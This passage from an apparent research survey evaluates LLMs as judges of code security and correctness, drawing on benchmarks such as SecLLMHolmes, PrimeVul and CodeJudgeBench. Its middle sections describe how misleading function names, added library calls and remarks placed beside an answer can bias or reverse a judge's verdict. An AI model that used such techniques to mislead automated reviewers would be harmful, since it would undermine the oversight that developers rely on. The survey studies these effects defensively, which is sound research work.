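How dangerous SHA-1 is depends on the program using it. In 2015, NIST told US federal agencies to stop using it for digital signatures, time stamps and other uses that need collision resistance. The policy, reprinted in NIST (2022), still allowed some uses, such as verifying old signatures. A verdict on the SHA-1 snippet alone would therefore depend on what the program does with the hash. The pairwise verdict hardly depends on this, because SHA-1 is not the more secure of the two in any ordinary use. Gemini called the pair a tie, although it could have chosen the more secure snippet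 without knowing anything about the rest of the program.

### The instruction that named SHA-1

DeepSeek V2.5 chose the SHA-1 snippet when the task still had its original instruction, which named SHA-1. Liu and colleagues blame the task for this. Under their prompt, the model had to choose the code that better met the security criterion "while following" the instruction, but neither snippet could both be secure and follow the instruction.

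DeepSeek's choice is defensible on those terms. A program that verifies old SHA-1 signatures has to compute SHA-1, and would stop working if a developer replaced SHA-1 with SHA-256. The benchmark's oracle would still have marked the choice as wrong, because it didn't account for the instruction. Gemini judged the pair a tie on the repaired version of the task, so the conflict doesn't excuse its verdict.

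The stated criterion also affects which differences a judge takes into account. Liu and colleagues removed it from the prompts of two of their trained judges, which always choose one side. On the security pairs, the score fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for the judge based on Mistral Nemo (from 10 wrong choices to 36) and from 91.8% to 73.9% for the judge based on Mistral-7B (from 17 to 54). The prompts no longer specified which quality mattered, so in some pairs the judges presumably chose the vulnerable code for some other merit.

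### Misreading, missing knowledge and bad weighing

Apart from DeepSeek's choice, the wrong verdicts in the three pairs have different causes. Claude misread the code, although the snippet contained everything it needed. Gemini misjudged `subprocess.run`, where the correct verdict depends on how the function treats its arguments, which the snippet doesn't show. For the hash functions, Gemini gave a remote risk as much weight as a well-known one.

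A developer who checks the judge's explanation will find some of these mistakes more easily than others. A text search for `exec` reveals Claude's error in seconds. To catch the error about `subprocess.run`, the developer has to know the function or look it up, and all three developers in the study would apparently have missed it. The timing argument is harder still, because timing attacks are real and every sentence about them may be true. The answer leaves out the weakness of SHA-1, so a developer could check it line by line and find nothing wrong unless they already knew about that weakness.

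These faults are not always easy to tell apart. Gemini may not have known how `subprocess.run` works, or it may have known and failed to apply that knowledge to Code B. Either fault would produce the same sentence in its answer, and Liu and colleagues don't report asking it about the function on its own, so we can't tell which it was.

The appendix contains similar faults in pairs about correctness and speed, where the labels come from running the code.

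In one correctness task, the program must extend a string into the shortest possible palindrome. Claude rejected the correct version on the grounds that the search started at the wrong end of the string. DeepSeek V2.5 rejected it because of an indexing error that can't occur. Both misdescribed the code they were shown, much as Claude did with `exec`. Liu and colleagues observe that models tend to concentrate on part of a function or on an unusual input and overlook other lines that matter. People also overlook details. In another task, all three developers missed a requirement to count only lower-case letters.

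A speed task resembles the `subprocess.run` case. DeepSeek preferred a handwritten loop for counting characters to Python's built-in `str.count`, which was faster. The built-in function runs as optimised machine code, but the snippet shows only its name. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may know little about how such functions work inside, while all the merits of a handwritten loop are visible in the code.

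DeepSeek also let a legitimate concern outweigh a more important one, as with the timing attack. It compared two programs that look for duplicates in a list, one of which stops as soon as it finds a duplicate. DeepSeek marked that version down for making unnecessary copies of the list. The copies were indeed unnecessary, but stopping early saved more time than the copying took.

### What three chosen examples can support

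Liu and colleagues picked these cases because they are interesting and easy to understand, and they shortened some of the code and answers. The examples show that each fault occurs, but they are weak evidence of how often, because an answer with one plain mistake is more likely to be chosen for an appendix than a vague or muddled one.

The appendix explains one of Claude's four wrong choices on the security pairs and two of Gemini's ties, out of about 113. Those two ties have different causes. The other ties could come mostly from false beliefs about library functions, mostly from bad weighing, or from something that neither example illustrates. A researcher would have to read about 50 of Gemini's ties, drawn at random, to estimate the share of any one cause to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

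The scores alone establish that Gemini 1.5 Pro often declared ties on easy security questions, but only one pair supports the claim that it did so because it misunderstands library functions. The evidence on Claude supports only the even narrower conclusion that a judge with a very high score can still misreport which functions a snippet calls.

The pairs also leave out much of what makes security review hard. Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their work covers self-contained snippets, whereas real projects spread the relevant code over many files. No judge had to find out where `pid` came from or what the program would do with the hash, so success on these pairs is no evidence that a model can do so.

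## Repaired code and safe library calls: SecLLMHolmes and PrimeVul

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, found that GPT-4 had wrongly reported an injection flaw in a database query, a year before Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same kind of mistake about a correct library call. They used SecLLMHolmes, a set of tests in which a judge gives a single verdict on a piece of code and explains it. All the models they tested are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the test design is still useful because it includes patched code and safe uses of risky functions. A judge can't get these right just by recognising names that look dangerous.

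### How GPT-4 got 43 programs out of 48

SecLLMHolmes contains 228 pieces of code. Ullah and colleagues wrote 48 of them by hand, in C and Python. These cover eight common CWEs, with an easy, a medium and a hard program for each, and every program has a vulnerable and a patched version. Another 30 pieces come from real projects, and 150 are altered copies of the hand-written ones. Ullah and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two versions of Google's PaLM 2 and three of Meta's Code Llama. The 17 prompts ranged from a bare question to instructions that gave the model the role of a security expert, defined the weakness or supplied worked examples.

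The prompts asked the judge whether a program contained a specific weakness, such as SQL injection. False alarms on patched code are therefore easy to interpret, because the judge is reporting the flaw that the repair removed.

Three security experts wrote short reference explanations for 48 of the 228 pieces of code and compared them until they agreed. One of the three then wrote the rest. GPT-4 extracted the verdict and the reason from each model's answer, and an automatic comparison checked whether the reason matched the expert's. A manual check of 100 cases found seven reasons wrongly accepted as matches, so the figures for reasons are less reliable than those for verdicts.

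GPT-4 did best, judging 43 of the 48 hand-written programs correctly (89.5% in the paper). It got that score with the best of 17 prompts, which was picked after seeing the results on those same programs. With the bare question it got 27 right, while flagging every program would get 24. Every prompt that reached 43 included a worked example of the same weakness and its repair, so GPT-4 had just seen what a fix looks like.

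The other models did worse, mostly because they flagged the patched versions. The largest Code Llama scored exactly 24 with several prompts. Ullah and colleagues concluded that, in practice, most of the models would mainly flag safe code as vulnerable.

The researchers also ran some of the tests ten times. One program copies a user's text and replaces special characters with longer codes. It reserves four bytes for each character, but the code for an ampersand takes five, so the copy can run past the end of the memory set aside for it, which is an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). The researchers put the bare question to five models, for this program and for its patched version. Each model's verdicts barely changed between runs, but none of the models could tell the two versions apart. PaLM 2's general chat model and Code Llama called both versions vulnerable in all ten runs. PaLM 2's coding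 model did the same, except in one run where it called the vulnerable version safe. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 called both versions safe every time.

With other prompts, GPT-4's verdict changed between identical runs, so a developer who asks only once can't tell whether another run would give a different answer. When the prompt gave it the role of a helpful assistant, GPT-4 found the flaw in six runs out of ten. Lowering the temperature (the setting for randomness) to zero raised the count only to eight. With another prompt, the same change lowered the count from seven to four.

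Real code was even harder. The 30 real samples are vulnerable and patched versions of code from the Linux kernel and three other C projects, covering 15 flaws that became public in 2023, after the models' training data ended. Ullah and colleagues shortened each file by removing comments and functions with no direct connection to the flaw. Every model still gave several wrong verdicts, and the models often flagged the patched versions as vulnerable. Worked examples had helped GPT-4 a lot on the hand-written programs but did not help on real code.

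### A safe query that every model flagged

One of the hard hand-written programs checks a user's name and password against a database. A function prepares an SQL query and, separately, the values that belong in it. Another function passes both to `pymysql`, a Python library for MySQL databases. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
def create_query(username, password):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s AND password = %s"
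    return query, (username, password)

def login(cursor, username, password):
    query, parameters = create_query(username, password)
    cursor.execute(query, parameters)
```

The last line above is safe because a comma separates the query from its parameters. `pymysql` treats `%s` as a placeholder and makes the values harmless before it sends the query. If the line read `cursor.execute(query % parameters)`, the program would be open to SQL injection, like the unsafe line in Python's old manual.

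GPT-4 reported SQL injection on the grounds that the function that builds the query uses the name and password without sanitising them, so any SQL commands in them would run. None of the other models interpreted the program correctly either. Ullah and colleagues give two explanations: the models treated `login` as passing only one argument to `execute`, and they seemed to lack the knowledge that `pymysql` sanitises the values itself. The first would be a misreading, like Claude's with `exec`, and the second a gap in knowledge, as Gemini may have had with `subprocess.run`. Either could explain GPT-4's answer.

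After reading the wrong verdicts, the researchers generalised both explanations. They write that the models "are not familiar with the safe practices of library functions" and lose track of data that passes through several functions and variables. They don't report how many errors had each cause. This program would be a poor test for telling the causes apart, because a judge has to both recognise safe library use and follow the data to pass it.

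### Misleading names and harmless calls

The altered copies show more directly what influenced the models' verdicts. Even trivial changes, such as extra spaces or renamed parameters, reversed some verdicts. The more revealing changes gave a function a misleading name or added a well-known library function without affecting whether the program was safe. The table counts verdicts that were right for the original program and wrong for the altered copy. The ranges cover five models, each with three prompts.

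| Change | New errors, all five models | New errors, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe function gets a name containing "vulnerable" | 0 to 5 of 12 | 0 to 3 of 12 |
| Vulnerable function gets a name containing "non_vulnerable" | 0 to 9 of 12 | 0 to 3 of 12 |
| Program gains a risky library function, used safely | 0 to 2 of 12 | 0 to 2 of 12 |
| Vulnerable program gains a sanitising function that doesn't fix the flaw | 0 to 6 of 9 | 0 to 5 of 9 |

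In the abstract, Ullah and colleagues write that changed names or added library functions can lead PaLM 2 and GPT-4 to wrong answers in "26% and 17% of cases, respectively". The 26% is probably PaLM 2's figure, not the figure for changed names, because the body of the paper gives 17% as GPT-4's figure for the robustness tests.

The evidence that models wrongly flag risky functions used safely is weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text says that all the models would report a vulnerability in a safe use of `strcat`, a C function that appends one piece of text to another without checking that there is room. In the detailed results, only 12 of 180 verdicts became wrong after the researchers added a risky function used safely, and PaLM 2's chat model made no new errors. This count excludes cases where a model had already flagged the patched program before the function was added.

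The explanations changed more than the verdicts. In the same test, 47 of the 180 explanations went from right to wrong. With the bare question, GPT-4's explanations went from right to wrong for 7 of the 12 programs, but its verdicts did so for only 2.

In one example from the paper, GPT-4 reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. When the researchers added a harmless call to `strcat` to the vulnerable version of the ampersand program, GPT-4 called the program vulnerable but blamed `strcat`. When they instead added `strncat`, a variant that limits how much text it appends, GPT-4 called the program safe. The original flaw was there both times, so GPT-4's verdict seems to have depended on the reputation of the added function.

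The same tendency leads to misses. In the test with sanitising functions, all nine programs were vulnerable, so every new error was a miss. GPT-4 newly missed five of the nine with one of the prompts on which it had scored 43 out of 48. It had no new misses with the other two prompts, though it may already have been missing some of these flaws with the bare question. Code Llama flagged nearly everything when given the bare question, but it switched to calling 9 of 12 vulnerable functions safe once their names contained "non_vulnerable".

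If a judge's false alarms come from names in the code, it can also miss a real flaw when the surrounding code looks well protected, so a high number of false alarms doesn't mean the judge is merely overcautious.

### PrimeVul's four outcomes

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, tested judges on PrimeVul, a much larger collection of patched code. It contains 6,968 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 228,800 others, all from real projects. The researchers checked samples from older datasets by hand or drew on an earlier check, and found that in most of these datasets only 24% to 60% of the functions labelled vulnerable really were. The labels were usually wrong because a security fix often changes several functions, and the dataset's builders had labelled all of them vulnerable. PrimeVul labels a function vulnerable only if the fix changed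 no other function, or if the public description of the flaw points to it. The first rule gave correct labels in 86% of the cases checked, and the second in 92%.

PrimeVul also includes 5,480 pairs, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its patched version. The two versions share at least 80% of their text. The judge sees one version at a time and gives a single verdict on each, so a pair has four possible outcomes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reasoning step by step, had these results on the test pairs:

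| Outcome | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions judged correctly | 6.2% | 12.9% | 22.7% |
| Both called vulnerable | 4.8% | 54.3% | 26.2% |
| Both called safe | 83.5% | 24.5% | 26.4% |
| Reversed (patched version flagged, vulnerable one passed) | 5.5% | 8.3% | 24.7% |

When a judge calls both versions vulnerable or both safe, the result resembles a tie in a pairwise verdict, because identical labels give a developer no reason to prefer the patched version. But a PrimeVul judge never compares the two versions, so it has not claimed that they are equally secure. Unlike a tie, the labels also show which error the judge made. If it called both versions vulnerable, it raised a false alarm on the patched one, and if it called both safe, it missed the flaw in the unpatched one.

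Ding and colleagues conclude that these models did no better than random guessing. By the share of pairs judged correctly, they did worse. But this measure favours random guessing, which treats the two versions as unrelated and gets about a quarter of the pairs right and another quarter reversed. Real judges tend to give near-identical texts the same label. A fairer measure compares how often a judge flags each kind of version. Let $C$, $V$ and $R$ be the shares of pairs that are correct, both called vulnerable, and reversed. The judge flags the vulnerable version in $C + V$ of the pairs and the patched version in $V + R$, so the gap between the two rates is

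$$
(C + V) - (V + R) = C - R.
$$

GPT-4 got 12.9% of the 564 pairs correct (73) and reversed 8.3% (47), a gap of 4.6 percentage points. If it had no ability to tell the versions apart, a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. GPT-4 probably picked up some difference between the versions, but far too little to be useful. It flagged 67% of the vulnerable functions and 63% of the patched ones. For GPT-3.5 the gap is 0.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

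The judges may also have needed code from outside the function. Ding and colleagues suspect that it may be impossible even for a person to judge a single function on its own, and they recommend giving models access to the surrounding code.

### Newer models on the same pairs

In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) followed that recommendation in tests that ran from August to October 2026. They used 200 PrimeVul pairs and gave the judges tools for searching the project's source code. Each judge first listed statements that an attacker might exploit, then investigated each one separately and confirmed it, ruled it out or marked it as uncertain. A function counted as vulnerable if the judge confirmed at least one statement. Otherwise it counted as safe, even if the judge had marked some statements as uncertain.

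Before running the tests, the researchers identified the exploitable statements in every vulnerable function. In 113 of the 200 functions, the patch left all of these statements unchanged. Often it only added code, typically a check just before the dangerous operation. A patched function may therefore contain the same risky memory copy, now preceded by a line that stops bad values from reaching it. This is the same situation as the safe call to `strcat`, and a judge that flags the memory copy without accounting for the check will flag both versions.

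| Judge | Vulnerable versions flagged | Patched versions flagged | Gap (points) | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | 42% | 23% | 19 | 23.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 59% | 37% | 22 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84% | 61% | 23 | 29.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 94% | 54% | 40 | 42% |

Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, did far better than GPT-4 had done in 2024. It missed only about one vulnerable function in sixteen, but it also flagged more than half of the functions that developers had already repaired. The gap between its flagging rates for vulnerable and repaired functions was 40 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for GPT-4. Some of the improvement may come from the search tools and the second phase, which GPT-4 did not have. The fixes are public, and two thirds of the vulnerabilities date from 2021 or 2022, so the models may have seen some of them in training. That would make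 the results look better than they would on new code.

Qwen 3.8, a much smaller model from Alibaba, made the opposite error, calling both versions safe in 107 of the 200 pairs. It would raise fewer false alarms than Opus 5.5 but miss more than half of the flaws. Each judge reversed the labels in only 5 to 13 pairs. As in 2024, the judges failed mostly by giving both versions the same label.

The second phase, which checked the findings of the first, removed many false alarms. After the first phase, every model had flagged something suspicious in nearly all of the patched functions. But checking also discarded some true findings. Qwen 3.8 listed an exploitable statement in 56% of the vulnerable functions in the first phase, but after checking, it confirmed one with a correct explanation in only 26%. Opus 5.5, at its medium reasoning setting, dropped much less, from 77% to 66%.

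More reasoning does not necessarily help a judge tell vulnerable code from its patched version. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave a fast DeepSeek model 187 PrimeVul pairs, one function at a time and without search tools. With its reasoning mode off, the model found 45% of the vulnerable versions and, by their figures, flagged about 27% of the patched ones. With reasoning on, it found 78% and flagged about 60%. Reasoning made the model flag both versions more often, and the gap between the two rates stayed at about 18 points.

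Giving models extra information about the code has had some success. *VulTriage* (2026) still uses PrimeVul's four outcomes to score its method, which adds descriptions of the code's structure and of common weaknesses. Pinzger and colleagues report that with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the method judged 147 of 435 pairs correctly (33.8%), the best of the earlier results they compared with their own.

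*TREAT* (2025), a broad evaluation of code models, reports the highest score, but on a different task. It showed the judge both versions together, and GPT-4.1 labelled both correctly in 90.8% of the pairs. A judge that sees the versions side by side can find the line that differs and infer its purpose, which is easier than detecting a check in one version alone. A developer who has both the old and the new code should therefore probably show the model both.

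Seeing both versions did not help every model, however. In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro called both versions vulnerable in 72.4% of the pairs. Its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, tied more than half of the security pairs on CodePrefBench. Both models saw the safe and vulnerable versions side by side and usually failed to favour the safe one, but the two tests differ too much to prove that Gemini models share this weakness.

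False alarms are also common on code outside such pairs. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that general-purpose models flagged between 15% and 46% of harmless functions. The paper argues for specialised security models and reports a false-alarm rate of 9.7% for its own model, so its authors had an interest in the comparison, but the general models' rates are in line with the other results. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 found 92.3% of the vulnerable functions and flagged 43.1% of the harmless ones.

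These rates would be much harder to live with in ordinary code, where vulnerable functions are rare. PrimeVul has about 33 other functions for each vulnerable one. If Sonnet 4.6 kept the same rates on such a mixture, its precision would be

$$
\frac{0.923}{0.923 + 33 \times 0.431} \approx 0.06,
$$

so only about one warning in sixteen would be true.

### When a flag on patched code may be right

A patch removes one known vulnerability but may leave others in the function, so a judge that flags patched code may have found a different, real flaw. SecLLMHolmes mostly avoids this problem because its prompts name the weakness. In the later tests, the judge looks for any vulnerability, and the simple four-way count treats every flag on patched code as an error.

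When a judge flags repaired code as vulnerable, some researchers now grade it by the flaw it reports. Under the grading instructions in *From SFT to RL* (2026), an analysis of patched code is incorrect only if it reports the repaired flaw as still present, with exactly the same root cause. An analysis that describes another flaw, even one of the same general type, is graded "unknown". That seems fair, since nobody has established whether the other flaw exists.

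Pinzger and colleagues scored their judges in a similar way, counting a pair as correct if the judge explains the real flaw in the vulnerable version and doesn't report that same flaw in the patched one. Under this rule, Opus 5.5's result rises from 42% of the pairs to 75.5%, or 151 of 200. Opus 5.5 flagged more than 100 of the patched functions, but it can have reported the repaired flaw in at most 49 of them. In over half of its apparent false alarms, it was therefore reporting something other than the repaired flaw.

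Under the lenient rule, a judge can invent a new flaw in every patched function without losing a point. The strict rule can also be too generous, since it accepts a correct label with a wrong explanation. When Pinzger and colleagues required the judge to identify the right statement for the right reason and still counted every flag on patched code as false, Opus 5.5 was correct on 73 of the 200 pairs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 59 correct pairs to 42. Opus 5.5's true success rate lies roughly between 36.5% and 75.5%, depending on how many of the other flaws it reported are real. A security expert would have to examine each of those flaws to narrow the range.

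## How order, wording and a request for a fix change the verdict

A judge can change its verdict on the same code when only the prompt changes. On SecLLMHolmes, adding a worked example to the prompt greatly improved GPT-4's verdicts. Other researchers have since tested smaller changes, such as swapping two answers or asking for a repair. Most of these experiments test judgments of correctness (whether code does what the task requires), so their error rates don't apply directly to security.

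### Swapping the two answers

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest problems. The tasks were writing code, repairing it and writing a test for it. Only one answer in each pair was right, according to the contest's own tests. Every judge saw each pair twice, once in each order, and had to pick a winner each time.

Swapping the order of the answers changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose the second answer in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B judged new code more accurately when the right answer came first, and repairs more accurately when it came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

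The gap in accuracy can understate how often a judge contradicts itself. Let $F$ be the share of pairs that it gets right only when the right answer comes first, and $L$ the share that it gets right only when the right answer comes last. Then

$$
\text{gap in accuracy} = |F - L|, \qquad \text{contradictory verdicts} = F + L.
$$

A judge with a gap of 14 points therefore contradicts itself on at least 14% of the pairs. If $F$ and $L$ are equal, the gap is zero, but the judge may still contradict itself often.

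Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were much better judges than the other models. The 17 tested averaged between 62.6% and 82.1% over the three tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest. None of the nine other judges reached 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, scored 65.6%, while two 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically as judges scored about 56%. But reasoning did not remove the order effect, which appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B, both reasoning models.

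Order probably matters less on CodePrefBench's security pairs because they are much easier than the pairs in CodeJudgeBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 98.1% of the security pairs right but averaged 59.1% on CodeJudgeBench. The safer code came first in about half of the 207 security pairs, and Mistral Large 2 made only one mistake, so its accuracy was almost the same whether the safer code came first or second. Order could have a larger effect on harder security pairs.

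### Ties that the procedure creates

Swapping the answers is also the most common remedy for order effects, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026). The usual method comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They ask the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times. If the verdicts conflict, they record a tie.

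Such a tie is not the judge's opinion. The judge may have picked a clear winner both times and never called the answers equal.

The rule can produce many ties. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, and asked three judges to compare them. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75.0% of cases, and the rule would turn all of these into ties. The test was deliberately hard, and even people could not always tell the answers apart.

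Under this rule, judges with very different faults can get the same score. Suppose that three imaginary judges compare 100 pairs and a tie earns half a point:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Recorded as ties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Always says "equal" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% |

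You can see only from the separate verdicts that the first judge reacts to position and the last one never chooses. CodeJudgeBench doesn't use the word "tie" but has the same problem. Its accuracy is averaged over both orders, so a pair with contradictory verdicts counts as half correct. Over 100 pairs, a judge could score 70% by being right on 70 and wrong on 30, or by being right on 40 and contradicting itself on 60.

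The ties on CodePrefBench have a different origin, because there the model itself usually declined to choose.

*JudgeLM* (2023) criticises the swap rule as a compromise that doubles the computation without making the judge more reliable. It proposes training the judge on both orders instead, as Liu and colleagues did with their CodeFavor judges. The criticism is fair, but the rule still keeps a verdict that depends on position from counting as a win, which matters if the verdicts will serve as training labels.

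Some conflicts after a swap come from random sampling rather than order. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges the same CodeJudgeBench pairs twice, unchanged, with a moderate amount of random sampling. A GPT model from OpenAI repeated its verdict on 85.1% of the code-writing pairs and 69.9% of the test-writing pairs. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model from Alibaba, repeated its verdict on 50.4% of the test-writing pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The swap rule also turns conflicts caused by this randomness into ties.

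### Remarks beside the code

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard mainly wanted to measure how judges react to irrelevant remarks. They tested 12 possible influences: the order of the two answers and 11 short notes about them, on matters such as tone, length, popularity and origin. Each note was worded to favour the first answer but gave no evidence about whether the code worked, and the code itself never changed. The judges were the GPT model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen3-4B, and each had to choose a winner.

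The table gives the two Qwen models' accuracy on code-writing pairs, both without a note and with the note that most increased their preference for the first answer.

| Judge | Right answer first | Right answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, no note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with note | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no note | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
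| Qwen3-4B, with note | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |

With the note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer about 92% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. It also repeated its verdict on 86.1% of the pairs, up from 58.6%. A researcher who checked only consistency would have thought the note improved the judge. However, this judge was barely better than guessing even without the note, so it had little knowledge to counteract the note's influence.

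Qwen3-4B was a better judge, and its results moved by about ten points in each direction. Its average hardly changed, because the note stayed with the first position when the answers were swapped. Judging in both orders would not cancel the influence of a remark attached to one answer, such as a comment in its source code.

For the GPT model, the right answer always came first, because testing both orders cost too much. Its accuracy on test-writing pairs was 77.5% without a note and ranged from 61.0% to 84.4% with one. The increases may mean only that the model chose the first answer more often. The decreases are easier to interpret. Some notes meant to favour an answer made the model reject it, even though it was right.

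The notes had more influence on difficult pairs. Depending on the note, the GPT model's accuracy ranged from 89.1% to 97.5% on easy code-writing pairs and from 45.8% to 75.0% on hard ones. In one easy example, a note in favour of the wrong answer cut the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave to the right choice from 0.98 to 0.59. The verdict was still right, but a note of the same strength would have reversed a closer decision.

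This suggests that irrelevant details affect security verdicts most where the judge is least sure, for example on a function and its patched version. The experiment did not cover security, and two of its three judges were far smaller than the models companies use for code review.

Qwen3-4B also gave a usable verdict in only 44.4% of cases. In many of the others, it either kept writing until it ran out of room or started solving the programming task itself. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard excluded all cases without a usable verdict from the accuracy figures. A benchmark that counts unusable output as a tie would have recorded ties in more than half of the cases, even though the judge had not found the answers equal.

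### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Many people who ask a model to review code also want to know what is wrong and how to fix it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that asking for this can make the model reject more correct code.

The study used over 700 small Python tasks from three public collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). Each task had a correct solution and a buggy one, and the judge gave a single verdict on whether a solution met the stated requirement. One prompt asked only for "yes" or "no", and another also asked for an explanation. The fullest prompt asked for a verdict and, if the answer was "no", an explanation and corrected code.

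Jin and Chen's "false negative" is correct code that the judge rejects. In security work the same term usually means a missed flaw, which is the opposite error. What they measured is closest to a false attribution. These are the shares of correct solutions that each judge rejected:

| Judge | HumanEval: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
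|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

All five judges rejected more correct code with the fullest prompt than with the shortest. The difference was 47 points for GPT-4o on HumanEval but only about 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects, and Mistral Small improved.

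GPT-4o also accepted fewer buggy programs, but this gain was small compared with the increase in wrong rejections. On MBPP, the fullest prompt prevented at most 19 wrong acceptances and caused 267 more wrong rejections, or about 14 for each bug it stopped. Half of the programs in this test were buggy, so the ratio would be worse in a project where most code is correct.

The prompt told the judge to give its verdict before explaining anything. If it did, none of its own written criticism could have influenced the verdict, so the request itself must have done so. One possible reason is that the prompt described further work only for a "no", which may have suggested that "no" was the expected answer. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a longer prompt may also imply stricter standards, such as good style, that were not part of the task.

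This result can be reconciled with CodeJudgeBench, where models that reasoned at length were the better judges, because the judges there had to choose between two answers. A judge that becomes more critical may find faults in both and still pick the better one. When it judges a single answer, the same habit produces a false alarm. Liu and Gao's security test fits this explanation, since reasoning made a DeepSeek model flag more vulnerable functions and also more patched ones.

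Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections by their main complaint. In 48.2% of them, the complaint was that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input that would show the error. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that was not in the task, 13.2% on an imagined boundary error and 11.7% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A security judge makes a similar mistake when it treats a value the program sets as one an attacker controls.

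GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 answers, and in 93% of these it rejected code that it described as correct in its explanation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself, it usually accepted code while pointing out supposed defects. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval code, it described the symptom correctly in 98.2% of cases but the kind of bug in only 59.1%. GPT-4o also graded these explanations, so the figures are approximate.

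The rejection rates may be somewhat too high, because a short task description can have more than one reasonable reading, and a judge that expects behaviour different from the reference solution's isn't necessarily wrong. This ambiguity can't explain GPT-4o's change from 35.9% to 87.9%, since the tasks and solutions were the same under every prompt.

### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen's remedy makes use of the fix. When the judge rejects a program and proposes a correction, their system runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. What happens next depends on the results:

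| Original program | Proposed fix | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same | Change the verdict to "yes" |
| Passes | Fails | Change the verdict to "yes" |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the "no" |
| Fails | Fails | Return to the benchmark's tests and ask the judge again, up to twice; if still unresolved, keep the "no" |

Averaged over the five judges, the share of correct programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The system also accepted slightly more buggy code in most cases. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the share of buggy code accepted rose from zero to 1.8%.

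Jin and Chen point out that these gains depend on good tests. The benchmarks supply tests written to distinguish correct solutions from faulty ones, and a developer who already has such tests needs a judge's opinion on correctness much less.

To check security warnings, the system would need tests that include hostile input. The two ways of starting `ps` that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged equally dangerous give the same output for an ordinary process number. If a judge correctly flagged the `os.popen` version and proposed `subprocess.run` as the fix, both programs would pass the ordinary tests with the same results, and the system would overturn the warning.

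Jin and Chen don't claim that their rates apply to security. They note that their programs are small and self-contained, while real reviews involve larger projects and other requirements, including security. None of their five judges is among the leading models of late 2026. Their experiment is still a reason to compare a security judge's false alarms with and without a request for a patch, since the difference could be large.

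### The stated criterion and the comments

Liu and colleagues directly tested how wording affects security verdicts, but only with two of their small CodeFavor judges, which always prefer one piece of code to the other. They removed the criterion or replaced it with a general one, and varied whether the code had comments. The table shows the judges' accuracy on CodePrefBench.

| Condition | Nemo: correctness | Nemo: security | Mistral-7B: correctness | Mistral-7B: security |
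|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific criterion, no comments | 63.0% | 95.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| No criterion | 64.8% | 82.6% | 55.0% | 73.9% |
| General criterion | 61.4% | 92.3% | 58.2% | 91.8% |
| Comments in the test only | 59.1% | 95.7% | 53.3% | 90.3% |
| Comments in training and test | 52.1% | 94.7% | 60.5% | 79.2% |

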